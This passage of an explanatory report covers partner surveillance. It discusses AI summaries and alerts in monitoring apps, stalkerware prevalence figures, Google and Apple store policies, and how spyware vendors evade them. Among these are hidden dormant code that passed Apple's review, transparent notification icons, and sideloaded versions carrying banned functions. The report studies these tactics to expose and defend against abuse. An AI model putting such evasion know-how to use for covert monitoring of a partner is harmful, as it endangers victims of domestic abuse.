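The AI functions in parental control apps are well documented, but their use against partners is not. None of the studies above describes anyone using AI to summarize or interpret a partner's messages, either through a monitoring app or a general chatbot. Tseng and colleagues collected the posts they studied before such chatbots became widely available. The closest documented practice is one AI Forensics found on Telegram, where users exchanged instructions for using chatbots such as Grok and Gemini to make sexual images of women.

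The risks to messages can therefore only be inferred from the software's functions. In an invented example, Laura sends and receives 200 messages a day, and her husband Tom has software that copies them all.

A summary would spare Tom most of the reading. From two short paragraphs a day, he could learn that Laura had complained about him to her sister, that a colleague had urged her to see a lawyer and that she had asked about the rent on an apartment. If the software also answered questions, he could ask whether she was planning to leave and get an answer based on months of conversations. A general chatbot could do much the same with copied text, and it has little means of checking whether the person who pastes in a conversation took part in it.

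Mood labels like BrightCanary's would let Tom compare Laura's relationships. If the software marked her chats with a male colleague "Friendly" and her chats with Tom "Worried", he might take this as evidence of an affair, when she was actually afraid of him. The labels could also show him whether his latest apology had worked.

A topic alert about violence, which could help a parent protect a child, might notify Tom when Laura told a friend that he had hit her, perhaps before the friend had replied. Alerts about a lawyer or a shelter would be just as revealing. Topic alerts are probably the most dangerous of the four functions, because a woman planning to leave may depend on her partner not finding out in advance.

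An image classifier that warns parents about nudity would pick out Laura's intimate pictures for Tom from among thousands of others, making it easier for him to threaten her with them or post them in a group like those on Telegram. If it also detected injuries, it might flag the photographs of bruises she was keeping for the police.

### How monitoring harms the person

Surveillance can give someone control even when it reveals nothing. On one of the forums that Tseng and colleagues studied, a self-described "heartbroken techie" remarked on how much people confess if they believe their partner has a detailed record of what they did, even when no record exists. If Laura knows that Tom can see some of her messages but not which ones, she has to assume he sees them all.

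She may then stop confiding in her sister, and her friends may hear from her less without knowing why. These are the people she would need if she decided to leave. Using another phone or removing the software might help, but if Tom noticed, he could become more dangerous. Technology can also isolate someone more directly. The survivor whose map app kept closing would have found it harder to get to unfamiliar places.

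Monitoring often accompanies other abuse. Levy and Schneier write that it can come before physical, emotional and sexual abuse, and can be a first step in financial fraud. Almansoori and colleagues cite reports that link dual-use apps to physical violence and murder. A controlling man may both monitor his wife and hit her, so these reports don't prove that monitoring makes people violent. But what he finds, or thinks he has found, can set off an attack. Tseng and colleagues cite research that identifies suspected infidelity as a leading trigger of partner violence in heterosexual couples.

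This is why a mistaken summary could be so dangerous. Suppose Laura's sister Kate, who is married, writes that she spent the night with a man called Marco, and Laura replies, "does anyone know??" If the software attributes Kate's message to Laura, the summary might report that Laura spent the night with Marco and is worried about people finding out. This error is realistic, because mSpy put messages under the wrong name when All About Cookies tested it. Tom wouldn't discover the mistake by opening the full conversation, since the wrong name would appear there too.

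Such errors can do harm even if they are rare, because one might be enough to convince a jealous husband. Laura can't correct the summary because she has never seen it. If Tom accuses her without explaining how he knows about Marco, her surprise at hearing the name may look like guilt. To defend herself, she would have to show him her phone and reveal Kate's secret. Even then, he might think she had altered the conversation.

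## How many people are spied on this way?

Nobody has a reliable total. Kaspersky finds stalkerware on the phones of roughly 30,000 customers a year. In one of its surveys, 7% of people said someone had secretly installed it on their devices, and the leaked records of monitoring companies contain millions of email addresses. The figures differ widely mainly because the first counts phones, the second relies on what people remember and believe, and the third counts the monitoring companies' customers. They also capture little of the partner monitoring done without special software, which German support workers encounter far more often than stalkerware.

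### Detections on protected phones

In 2023, Kaspersky detected 195 different stalkerware apps and counted 31,031 affected users in 175 countries, based on data from devices running its product. It counts each user once, even if its scanner repeats the warning. Repeated warnings are common because support organizations often advise victims to leave the stalkerware in place to avoid alerting the abuser.

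The count misses anyone who doesn't use Kaspersky's software on their phone, and anyone whose partner monitors them through a cloud backup or a family locator instead of stalkerware. A woman whose husband set up her phone may be especially unlikely to be counted. Most of the sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested came with instructions to switch off Google's scanner, and a man who follows those instructions is unlikely to leave another scanner running.

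A detection doesn't show who installed the app. mSpy accounted for 899 of the affected users in 2023, and some of them may have been teenagers whose parents had bought it.

The count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many phones Kaspersky scans, and the company mentions only "millions of anonymous volunteer participants". About 0.3% of the phones had stalkerware if 10 million took part, or 0.06% if 50 million did.

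For the same reason, the country figures are a poor guide to where stalking is common. Russia had 9,890 affected users in 2023 and the United States had 799, although the United States has more than twice as many people. Kaspersky is a Russian company and probably has far more customers in Russia.

### Has stalkerware become less common?

Kaspersky's yearly counts rose sharply in 2019, then fell by more than half. The 2021 figure below is the company's five-year total minus the other four years.

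| Period | Users affected by stalkerware |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 |
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2021 | About 32,700 |
| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |
| 2024 and 2025 together | More than 34,000 |

According to Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020), the monthly number of affected users rose from 4,483 in January 2019 to 11,052 in December. That same year, the company introduced a prominent stalkerware warning and helped found the Coalition Against Stalkerware, so some of the rise may reflect its greater effort to find stalkerware.

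The count then fell every year until 2023, when it rose by 5.86%, according to heise online's *Kaspersky report*. That year, the number of affected users grew by about 1,800 in Russia and its neighbors and by about 1,400 in Asia and the Pacific, but fell in Europe and Latin America.

The latest figures, from Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026), are more than 34,000 affected users in 2024–2025 and 127,000 over five years. If the 34,000 were spread evenly over two full years, that would be 17,000 a year, 45% fewer than in 2023.

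But the period may not cover two full years. Digital Terminal's *India Records Highest Tech-Enabled Abuse Burden in APAC, Says Kaspersky* gives the Indian figures as 2,148 devices in 2024 and 264 in "early 2025". If the worldwide data also stop early in 2025, and other countries followed the Indian pattern, about 31,000 of the 34,000 users belong to 2024, almost the same number as in 2023. India may not be typical, and "early 2025" may describe only the Indian figures, so the apparent halving could still be real.

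Kaspersky's customers have changed as well. Its percentages for 2019 imply about 3,800 affected users in the United States. By 2023 that count had fallen by almost four-fifths, while Russia's had fallen by little more than a third. American stalkers may have lost interest faster than Russian ones, but Kaspersky may also have lost American customers. In 2024 the United States banned sales of its software, and Google removed its apps from the Play store. The ban can't explain much of a worldwide fall, because so few of the affected users were American by then. Google's removal of the apps could matter more, since it made the scanner harder to get in every country.

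Other security companies have reported different trends. Avast reported a 239% rise between 2020 and 2023, while Kaspersky's count fell over the same period. Malwarebytes reported a decline in 2023, when Kaspersky's count rose slightly. Each company has its own customers and its own list of apps to detect. When a company adds a popular app to its list, detections can jump even if there are no new victims.

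Kaspersky also identified 33 previously unseen stalkerware families, which are groups of closely related apps. This shows that developers are still releasing products, but it doesn't measure how many people use them. If a seller relaunched an old service with new code, the number of families could rise without any new customers.

Altogether, the telemetry supports a real fall among Kaspersky's customers between 2019 and 2022, and leaves open what has happened since 2023.

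### What victims report

Surveys can reach people who have never installed a virus scanner. A January 2024 survey commissioned by Kaspersky covered 1,000 people aged 16 or over in each of 21 countries, all of whom were or had been in a relationship. About 23% had experienced some form of online stalking by someone they had recently started dating. Ten percent reported that someone had tracked their location, 10% that someone had got into their email or social media accounts, and 7% that someone had secretly installed stalkerware.

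The 7% is hard to interpret. Only 37% of the respondents felt confident that they knew what stalkerware was, and fewer than a tenth of those could identify everything it can do. A woman who found location sharing switched on might call that stalkerware, and one with a well-hidden app on her phone would answer no. The published summary also doesn't make clear whether the 7% is a share of all respondents or only of those who had been stalked online. If it is only of those stalked online, the share of all respondents is below 2%.

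The average also doesn't represent the world's population, because as many people were interviewed in Singapore as in India. The interviews took place online, which leaves out anyone without internet access or enough privacy to answer. Women whose partners read their screens also have good reason not to report it in an online survey.

Kaspersky's newer survey, of 7,600 people in 19 countries, covered a much wider range of behavior. Nearly 46% had experienced at least one form of technology-enabled abuse in the past year, but the most common form, at 16.7%, was being blocked or excluded in a hurtful way. About 8.5% reported digital stalking, which can include a stranger following someone across social networks as well as a husband monitoring his wife through an app.

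Digital Terminal reports that current partners were responsible for 10% of the abuse cases and former partners for 6%, compared with 40% for people the victim didn't know. If the same shares applied to digital stalking, current and former partners would have stalked about 1.4% of all respondents during the year. The true figure is probably higher, because a stranger can easily send an insult, but a partner has far more reason and opportunity to check where someone is.

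The results of national surveys depend just as much on the question. *Ein Viertel der Deutschen hat digitale Gewalt erlebt* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 25% of the 1,004 people in a representative survey had experienced "digital violence" at some point in their lives. That is just over half the percentage Kaspersky found for a single year, probably in part because Bitkom asked about insults, threats, bullying and intimate photos, and few people would describe being blocked as violence. Neither percentage measures how many people have monitoring software on their phones.

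### What people admit to doing

Many victims don't know that a partner is monitoring them, so it helps to ask the people who do the monitoring as well. In the 2024 survey, 12% of respondents admitted to having installed stalkerware or changed settings on a partner's phone, and 9% admitted to having pressured a partner to install a monitoring app. Similar shares reported being on the receiving end, with 13% saying that a partner had installed an app or changed their settings and 10% saying they had felt pressured to install one.

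The close match between these figures is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because both could be too low by about the same amount. The 13% would leave out victims who never found out, and the 12% would leave out people who didn't admit to monitoring someone because they were ashamed or afraid of the law. The question about settings is also so broad that a man could truthfully answer yes if he had turned on location sharing on his girlfriend's phone at her request.

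Williams (2026), in *Violence against women*, reports Kaspersky's finding that 10% of Italians have used software to track another person's location or digital activity. This figure includes parents tracking their children, so it doesn't measure partner surveillance alone. The sample was probably small. The survey included 400 people from India, and if it included as many from Italy, the 10% represents about 40 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

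Attitudes have changed more than reported behavior. In 2021, 70% of respondents to Kaspersky's survey opposed monitoring a partner without their knowledge, but by 2024 only 54% did. The share who found it acceptable in some circumstances rose from 17% to 38%. Over the same period, the share who reported that a partner had installed an app or changed their settings went from 14% to 13%, and the share who had felt pressured fell from 15% to 10%. People may have become more willing to excuse secret monitoring without doing more of it, or they may have moved to methods the questions didn't cover.

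Many people wouldn't need an app to spy on their partner, since about 52% of respondents said they had full access to their partner's phone. Most of these couples presumably just trust each other, but if one of them becomes suspicious, they can already read the other's messages.

### What support workers see

The best evidence on abusers' methods comes from people who help victims. Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt ("A Team Against Digital Violence"), a German initiative that advises women's shelters and counseling services, surveyed 175 professionals and published the results in November 2026. They estimated that about half of the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) gives the exact figure as 51% of consultations.

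The survey then counted how often the professionals mentioned each method per 100 consultations that involved technology:

| Method | Mentions per 100 consultations |
|---|---|
| Signing in to her accounts or using her phone, all forms together | 91.2 |
| Linking her messaging app to the abuser's computer (included above) | 24.3 |
| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 |
| Stalkerware | 2.8 |

*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), an article from the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, points out that these numbers aren't percentages. If a man reads his former girlfriend's email, opens her Instagram account and has linked her WhatsApp to his laptop, one consultation can produce three mentions. The 91.2 mentions may therefore come from far fewer than 91 consultations. Schwarzbeck treats the numbers as percentages and writes that 90% of cases involved this kind of access, which the figures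 don't establish.

The difference matters less for stalkerware. Even if every mention came from a different consultation, the software came up in at most about 3 of every 100 consultations involving technology, or between 1 and 2 of every 100 overall.

Support workers probably miss a good deal of stalkerware, because a disguised app is much harder for a woman to notice than an unfamiliar computer in her list of signed-in devices. Even if support workers recognized only one case in ten, the corrected figure would be 28 mentions per 100. That is slightly more than for linked messaging apps but less than a third of the total for account and phone access, so the broad conclusion would still hold.

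The 2.8 figure also doesn't cover all monitoring software. According to Schwarzbeck, more than one in five consultations concerned location tracking, and the tools included vehicle trackers and parental controls on phones. A man who tracks his wife through a parental control app could therefore appear in the survey but not in the stalkerware count.

The professionals surveyed also estimated from memory, and those with an interest or training in the subject may have been more likely to take part, which would push the figures up. The survey's authors think the figures are more likely too low, because staff can overlook technical abuse and victims may be too ashamed to mention it. They also run a technical help center for shelters in Berlin and favor more such centers, so they have some stake in the result. The abusers in the survey include relatives, friends, neighbors and people at work as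 well as partners.

German police put the share much lower. Schwarzbeck reports that they record the internet as a means of committing the offense in about 13% of partner violence cases. But the police see only reported offenses, and a German study of unreported crime suggests that about 5% of offenses are reported. An officer investigating an assault may also have no reason to ask who can read the victim's email.

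WAVE, a European network of women's organizations, interviewed a specialist support team for *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*. The team received 62% more referrals in the first nine months of 2025 than in all of 2024, which means its monthly rate more than doubled. The team says survivors and professionals have become better at identifying this kind of abuse, so the increase doesn't show that the abuse itself doubled.

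Support services never meet most of the people affected. In Kaspersky's *One in three victims of tech-enabled abuse face real-world consequences* (2026), 22% of those who had experienced technology-enabled abuse had taken no action, and few had turned to formal support. People who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to ask for help with it. Women who reach a shelter have often suffered the most serious violence, and their partners may use different methods from those of a jealous boyfriend who occasionally checks a phone.

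### What leaked customer records add

Leaks from monitoring companies suggest far more users than telemetry does. The 2024 mSpy leak contained 2.4 million email addresses, while Kaspersky found mSpy on the phones of 899 customers in 2023. A leak at Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie exposed about 3.2 million addresses.

The number of email addresses in mSpy's records doesn't equal the number of victims, however. The records went back ten years and came from its customer support system, so they included people who had asked a question and perhaps never bought anything. One person may have used two addresses. Many customers were parents, but nobody has established what share. Some buyers also never get the software to work.

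The Catwatchful leak gives a rough idea of the size of that last group because it revealed both accounts and phones. The company had 62,050 accounts but data from only about 26,000 devices, or 42 for every 100 accounts. If the same ratio held for Cocospy and its two sister apps, their 3.2 million addresses would correspond to about 1.3 million phones. This estimate is weak because it relies on one small company, and it would still include children's phones.

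Even so, Catwatchful shows that telemetry misses a lot. Over several years, this one little-known app had collected data from almost as many devices as Kaspersky found in one year across 195 apps.

Leaks include nearly all the customers of the hacked companies, but those companies may have had more customers or worse security than most. Leaks also leave out the customers of companies that haven't been hacked and people who monitor a partner with a shared password or a phone's built-in functions.

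### How all the figures can be correct

A hypothetical country with 100 million phone owners shows how one underlying number can produce all of these results. Each year, 1 million of them have a hidden app on their phone that a partner installed. If we assume for simplicity that the victims are different every year, 10 million people have been spied on after ten years.

| What someone counts | Assumptions | Result |
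|---|---|---|
| One antivirus company's detections in a year | It protects 2% of phones and catches half the apps | 10,000 people |
| Victims in a survey about the past ten years | Half ever found out | 5% of the population |
| Admissions in the same survey | Three in ten people who did it admit it | 3% of the population |
| One seller's leaked records after ten years | It supplied 4% of these partners and an equal number of parents | 800,000 customers |

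A newspaper could report any of these results accurately. The survey's 5% represents 5 million people, 500 times as many as the antivirus company detected. Most of the gap arises because the company has data from only one phone in 50 and counts cases over one year, while the survey covers ten.

The real figures are even harder to compare, because they also come from different countries and use different definitions. Digital Terminal writes that Kaspersky's detections on 2,370 devices in India corroborate a survey in which 21% of Indians reported digital stalking. If that 21% applied to all adults in India, it would mean about 200 million people. The detections don't contradict that estimate, but they are too few to confirm it.

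Far more people almost certainly have a partner's monitoring app on their phone than Kaspersky detects. The number is probably also well below what the 7% in its survey would imply for whole populations, given how few respondents knew what stalkerware was. The leaks make it plausible that monitoring software has been on millions of phones over the past decade, though nobody knows how many belonged to partners and how many to children. Partners who spy through an account or an unlocked phone very likely outnumber those who use stalkerware.

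### Monitoring that uses AI

None of these surveys, detection counts or leaks measures AI-assisted monitoring of partners separately. Telemetry would be a poor way to measure it, because a scanner can recognize a monitoring app on a phone but can't detect AI analysis done elsewhere. That analysis usually happens later, on the seller's servers or in a chatbot where the person monitoring has pasted the messages.

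Victims and support workers also can't tell whether an abuser used AI to go through the messages. If a man confronts his wife with something she wrote to her sister, she may work out that he has her messages, but not whether he read them himself or asked an AI for a summary.

A future survey could estimate the number by asking people who admit to reading a partner's messages whether they have used AI to search, summarize or interpret them. It would need to cover ordinary chatbots as well as monitoring apps, and messages copied from a shared account as well as those collected by stalkerware. Since 12% admitted in 2024 to installing software or changing settings, enough people would probably answer honestly to make the survey useful, even though its estimate would be too low.

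## What do Google and Apple allow, and do their rules work?

Google allows apps in its store to monitor children or employees, provided the monitored person can see the app. It doesn't allow apps for monitoring a partner, even with the partner's consent. Apple relies more on technical limits that stop one iPhone app from accessing another's data. Google's rules have made the apps in its store less invasive, but several developers have kept the forbidden functions in versions they distribute outside the store.

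### Texts and call logs on Android

In October 2018, Google restricted which apps could read a phone's text messages and call history. Since then, an app has generally needed to be the phone's default app for texting or calling, or its default voice assistant, to get this access. Android Police (2018) reported that the same update explicitly banned "commercial spyware apps".

Google makes exceptions, but not for parents. A 2024 version of its guidance lists 15 uses that may qualify, including backups, spam blocking and managing employees' phones. Family locators, call recorders and apps that control a phone remotely don't qualify. A company may therefore be able to get an app from Google's store that archives its employees' texts, but a parent can't get one that reads a child's texts.

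Ordinary parental control apps lost functions as a result. In April 2025, Norton still listed text monitoring and scheduled call blocking as disabled in its Norton Family app. ESET's parental app lost its SOS button in January 2019, according to the company's *Changes in Phone and SMS services*, although few people would consider that feature surveillance. Google's 2024 list of possible exceptions does include emergency alerts.

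Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 15, prohibits apps from using other permissions to get data that the restrictions on texts and call logs would deny them. For example, an app may not get the same messages by reading them off the screen.

### The stalkerware ban

Google banned stalkerware from its store on October 1, 2020. Its current policy classifies stalkerware as malware and defines it as code that collects personal data from a device and sends it to someone else for monitoring. This definition would also cover most parental control apps, so Google exempts apps designed and marketed exclusively for purposes such as monitoring children or employees.

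An exempt app must not present itself as a spying tool or hide what it tracks. It must show a notification the whole time it is running, and its icon must clearly identify it. The store page must disclose the monitoring, and neither the page nor the app may link to a version elsewhere that breaks these rules. The app must also obtain consent, but whoever is holding the phone during setup can give it. If a husband sets up the app on his wife's phone, the notification therefore protects her better than the consent requirement does.

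Developers must also label the app as a monitoring tool in a file that Google's reviewers can check. Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag* lists three labels: child monitoring, enterprise management, and "other", which reviewers assess individually. Google Play Protect then warns the phone's user that a monitoring app is installed. The system depends on developers labeling their apps honestly or reviewers noticing when they don't.

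None of these conditions limits how much data a monitoring app may collect or how it may analyze that data. Another rule restricts apps to the data their advertised features need. Under that rule, an app that advertises AI summaries of a child's chats can collect the chats. Google also forbids apps to use the accessibility service to plan and carry out actions on their own, which excludes some AI agents but not AI that only reads and summarizes.

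### Why the exception leaves out a consenting spouse

Google forbids the use of monitoring apps on a spouse "even with their knowledge and permission". A constant notification doesn't change this.

Google's first draft of the policy was more lenient. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* (2020) reports that Google announced the policy on September 16, 2020. Threatpost quoted a version that allowed people to track a spouse without permission if the app displayed a persistent notification. The strict wording appears in Google's *Stalkerware* (2020), which took effect on October 1.

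The policy gives no reason for treating parents and spouses differently. The most likely reason is that a parent's authority over a young child doesn't depend on the child's consent, whereas only consent could justify monitoring a spouse. An app store can't tell whether that consent is genuine. Targets of abuse often know about the software and tolerate it out of fear, so neither a notification nor a ticked consent box would show that they were free to refuse.

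The strict rule also affects couples who have nothing to fear from each other. A woman who runs alone at night may want her husband to track her route, but developers can't sell a monitoring app for that purpose in Google's store. She can still share her location through an ordinary map or messaging app, so the rule is only a small inconvenience to her.

A bigger weakness is that Google can check how a developer markets an app but not whose phone it is installed on. A man can install an approved child-monitoring app on his wife's phone. She would see the icon and the notification but might not be able to remove the app. Google normally forbids apps from using the accessibility service to prevent their own removal, but it makes an exception for parental control apps when a parent or guardian authorizes it. The app can't verify that the person authorizing it is the phone user's parent or guardian.

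Privacy International raised a similar objection in 2020, arguing that monitoring apps for parents and employers are technically identical to stalkerware. It wanted Google to build protections into Android that are based on what an app can do, rather than rely on developers' goodwill.

### Apple's rules

An iPhone app normally can't read another app's messages, and Apple doesn't let outside developers read the whole screen, which Android's accessibility service allows. Apple instead gives makers of parental control apps approved tools. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* describes tools for managing a child's use of a device and for showing parents which websites the child has visited through a particular app.

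Mobile device management offers much more control. Companies use it to configure and restrict employees' phones remotely, and some makers of parental control apps adopted it too. In 2019, Apple limited the use of mobile device management in App Store apps to businesses, schools, government agencies and, "in limited cases", parental control companies. The rule, reproduced by iClarified, also forbids these apps from selling users' data or disclosing it to third parties.

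Apple has had a rule against hidden recording since at least 2018. An app that records someone's activity, including through the camera or microphone, must get explicit consent and show a clear visual sign that it is recording.

Apple has also included a tool called Safety Check in the iPhone's settings since 2022. It shows which people and apps have access to data such as location and photos, and lets the phone's owner withdraw all access at once or review it individually. This helps with shared accounts and forgotten location sharing, which rules about apps don't address. But a controlling partner may notice the change. If Laura's location disappeared from Tom's phone, he would probably ask why, so she might need a safety plan before using the tool.

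### Rules on advertising

In August 2020, Google banned ads for products meant to track someone without their permission, but exempted products for parents who monitor underage children. A seller could therefore try to comply by rewording its website without changing the software. Malwarebytes called the policy incomplete for this reason, and journalists later found stalkerware still appearing in Google's search results.

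Checking a seller's website may not be enough either. Someone who read only the visible text on mSpy's page would have missed the hidden advertising to spouses that Citizen Lab found.

Apple sells advertising in its App Store only for apps already listed there, so a monitoring app must pass Apple's review before it can advertise to people searching the store.

### Two apps that passed Apple's review

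According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), experts review every app in the store, and Apple scans each one for malware. Two recent cases raise different doubts about how much these checks catch.

KidsGuard Pro was still in the App Store in late November 2026. Its listing addresses parents but calls the app "stealthy" and says it works discreetly. It also promises that buyers can remotely hear what is happening around the monitored phone. Secretly recording a room would break Apple's rules, and Google doesn't allow apps to advertise that they operate in secret.

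The listing doesn't prove that an iPhone app can do this. The buyer installs the store app on their own phone, and a second component, called the Assistant, goes on the monitored one. Apple's reviewers may therefore have checked an app that only displays the results. Customers also complain about the recording, which one wrote "almost never works". The listing is better evidence that Apple tolerates advertising for covert monitoring than that Apple's technical limits have failed.

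UltraMob is spyware and was never a parental product. Its Italian maker, Robco, sells to government clients, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026). From April 2026, UltraMob was available in the App Store as MySupport, an app presented as a way for Italian customers to test their phone signal and internet connection.

The app got its permissions through features that seemed to need them. It asked people to repeat spoken numbers in an "audio test", which gave it access to the microphone, and it offered to remove duplicate contacts and photos. The Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno exposed the app in *UltraMob* (2026), which found that the spying functions stayed dormant until someone entered a code for a "Pro" version and ran a separate automated shortcut. A reviewer without the code would have seen what looked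 like a network tool. The group lists 11 versions released between April 2 and September 30.

Apple removed the app on October 7, after the researchers reported it, according to anoni.net's *UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026). *Spyware Posed as a Network Test App* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apple confirmed finding hidden code that collected users' data. The app had fewer than 5,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026), and the researchers found no victims. The campaign continued, and nine days after the removal a new page appeared on the same infrastructure, imitating a lottery website and urging visitors to install the spyware.

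A stalkerware developer could hide functions from reviewers in the same way. But Apple's technical limits still restricted UltraMob after it passed review. It could read WhatsApp data only by exploiting a flaw in the barrier between iPhone apps, and a system update has since blocked that access. For the microphone, location and photos, it only had to get someone to approve access.

Nobody outside Apple can say how unusual the case is. Tsai, a software developer, suspects that the store contains many similar apps, because researchers seem unlikely to keep finding them by luck. That is reasonable, but a few discoveries aren't enough to tell whether there are dozens or thousands.

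### How developers responded to Google's rules

Google's review has failed a similar test. In *Catch Me If You Scan*, Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings (2025) cite researchers who put an experimental spyware app called InstaCam in Google's store, where it remained available for weeks. Vijay and colleagues also studied how established developers responded when the rules changed. They compared 82 app versions from four product families, released between 2012 and 2025. Of these, 75 were official releases and seven were modified copies from unofficial markets. They examined the code and ran apps on test phones to see what the apps did.

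| Product family | In Google's store | Outside the store |
|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | Removed in 2019; a limited version returned in October 2023 | Fuller versions, one of them disguised |
| TrackView | Full app until late 2021; now only a viewer | Full surveillance app |
| mLite and mSpy | mLite, with location tracking and app monitoring | mSpy, which also monitors messages and calls |
| TheTruthSpy | None | Full surveillance app, renamed PhoneParental in 2024 |

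Google's 2018 limits on access to texts and call logs changed the apps in its store, but slowly. mLite kept the forbidden permissions until December 2019, 11 months after Google's deadline. Cerberus left the store, and the versions on its own website still have these permissions. TheTruthSpy and mSpy, which weren't in the store, didn't comply with the limits.

The 2020 ban had less effect. mLite added the monitoring label in June 2023, probably about seven months late, since Google began to require the label only in November 2022. Vijay and colleagues describe the delay as nearly three years because they count from the 2020 ban. TrackView's viewer and the new Cerberus store app lacked the label in every version the researchers examined. Cerberus's developer describes it as protection against theft, and so may argue that it isn't a monitoring app. That would expose a gap in the rule, since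 the same functions can help someone find a stolen phone or track a wife.

Some developers complied only in form, with notifications that are unlikely to alert the person being monitored. Since May 2018, mLite has used a transparent notification icon, so the phone's owner sees nothing in the status bar. mSpy titles its notification "Foreground Service", which looks like part of the phone's own software. An automated check might still detect a notification in both cases.

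### One app in the store, another outside it

Google removed TrackView from its store in late 2021. The developer then split it into a viewer, which the person monitoring installs on their own phone, and a surveillance app, which comes from the developer's website. Google accepts the viewer, which collects nothing secretly from the phone it is on and so seems harmless to a reviewer on its own. But the researchers found links to the sideloaded app in the viewer's code, and Google's policy expressly forbids such links.

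Cerberus instead offers different versions of its app. The store version can take a photo after someone fails to unlock the phone, which could help identify a thief. The disguised version can secretly take one whenever the person monitoring sends a command. The disguised version also uses the accessibility service to read what other apps display, while the store version uses accessibility functions only for the text in its own menus.

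This arrangement benefits the developer even if few customers use the store version. A listing in Google's store makes the brand look respectable and helps people find it, and those who want more can go to the developer's website. But a parent who reads that Cerberus is in Google's store may assume that Google has also approved the version on the website.

Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's policies mainly displace abusive functions rather than eliminate them. Their evidence supports this for the four families they studied, since every function Google forbade in a store app remained available elsewhere. But they chose those families partly because each illustrated a known way of dealing with the rules, so a developer that gave up when Google removed its app was less likely to appear in the study.

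The study also counted functions rather than people. Sideloading takes more effort and triggers more warnings than installing a store app, so some jealous partners may give up or settle for a visible app. The number of dual-use apps that researchers found in Google's store fell sharply between 2018 and 2020, before the stalkerware ban, which suggests that they became harder to find. Nobody has measured how many would-be stalkers these obstacles stopped.

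### Why permission limits don't stop a partner

Every Android app declares which version of Android its developer built it for. To keep old apps working, Android applies many new privacy limits only to apps that declare a recent version. Google requires developers in its store to keep updating the version they declare, but a vendor that distributes an app from its own website can keep declaring an old one. Vijay and colleagues found that TheTruthSpy did this for years, which let it avoid restrictions such as those on access to stored files.

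Jadhav and colleagues looked for signs that newer versions of Android had removed functions from stalkerware. Only 335 of their 8,428 samples, collected up to December 2022, declared Android 11 or later. Of those 335, 136 (41%) could still log calls, compared with 54% of all the samples they could analyze.

The lower share doesn't prove that the new version helped, because the newer samples may have come from different products. The continued logging doesn't prove that it failed either, because Android 11 replaced a broad permission for phone information with a narrower one for phone numbers and didn't ban access to the call log. The 136 samples show that developers could adapt to the change without giving up logging.

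Most of these limits also depend on what the phone's user chooses. For example, Android 10 lets the user allow an app to see the location only while the app is in use. A partner who installs the software can make that choice himself. Jadhav and colleagues found that 765 of the samples (9%) had no spying functions and requested no permissions, because they only guided the person installing the real software.

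Limits that take effect after installation may help more. Since version 12, Android has shown an icon whenever an app uses the camera or microphone, no matter who granted the permission. Android can also withdraw permissions from an app that nobody has opened for months, which may affect software that hides from the phone's owner. Vijay and colleagues propose going further by showing repeated warnings, which can't be dismissed, whenever an app hides its icon while tracking location. A woman being monitored would see these warnings on her phone, but her partner might see them too.

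### What has changed since Android 14

The results from Jadhav and colleagues cover Android 13 and earlier. Android 14 and later versions restrict sideloaded apps' use of the accessibility service more tightly. The researchers expect this to have a significant effect, since many products depend on that service to read chats. There seems to be no comparable count of apps built for the newer versions.

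The new controls haven't ended the practice. An mSpy version from May 2025 could still use the accessibility service to read other apps. In 2026, a page distributing the Android version of UltraMob had instructions to turn off Play Protect and grant the same kind of access. Developers still consider the method worth using, but these cases don't show how often it now fails.

Android 15 also brought stricter requirements for new and updated apps to support recent versions of Android. Jadhav and colleagues note that these apply mainly to apps in Google's store, so they have little effect on vendors that distribute software themselves.

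Google has recently tightened its store rules again. The Hacker News (2026) reports that developers of apps built for Android 17 must justify constant access to a phone's precise location, with checks due to start on October 27. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* describes a similar requirement for apps that want continuing access to the whole contact list. A family locator can probably justify constant tracking, since that is its main purpose, and the store's rules don't cover apps installed from outside it.

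Developer verification could affect apps outside Google's own store. According to Google's policy timetable, since September 30, 2026, a verified developer has had to register any app from a participating store in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand before people can install it on a certified Android phone. It is unclear how much this affects stalkerware, because many vendors distribute their apps from their own websites rather than through another store.

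If verification covers those vendors, banned developers could find it harder to return under a new name. But verifying who released an app doesn't show what the app does. mSpy already does business under its own name and might be willing to register. Other developers could use a front company. Osservatorio Nessuno believes that UltraMob's makers probably passed Apple's developer verification with MKV Srls, a company that has since closed.

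## How well does security software detect it?

The best Android security apps now find nearly all popular stalkerware, but Google Play Protect found only about half of it in the latest test. All of these products look for software on the phone, so they can't detect a partner who reads messages through a shared account. Even a correct warning can put the phone's owner in danger if the person monitoring sees it first.

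### Why antivirus companies called it "not-a-virus"

For years, antivirus companies either ignored commercial monitoring software or gave it a mild label such as "not-a-virus" or "potentially unwanted application". IAPP's *Kaspersky to issue stalkerware alerts to Android users* reports that a 2018 study by New York University and Cornell University found that most antivirus products didn't treat stalkerware as malware because it wasn't illegal. Kaspersky's *The stalkerware problem, and its solution* says the software was legal in some countries and in a gray area in many others. It adds that security companies are not legally allowed to call legally sold software malicious. That is a broad claim about many countries' laws, but a company that feared lawsuits from vendors had an obvious reason to choose a vague label.

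The "not-a-virus" label could mislead the people it was supposed to help, since a woman who saw it beside an unfamiliar app might reasonably leave the app alone. Kaspersky's *Could someone be spying on you through your phone?* (2019) announced a replacement that April. The new warning, Privacy Alert, tells users that commercial spyware is monitoring their private information. CyberScoop reported that Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was pressing antivirus companies to do more at the time. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, founded later that year, now advises companies to distinguish stalkerware clearly from ordinary malware.

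### Deciding which apps to flag

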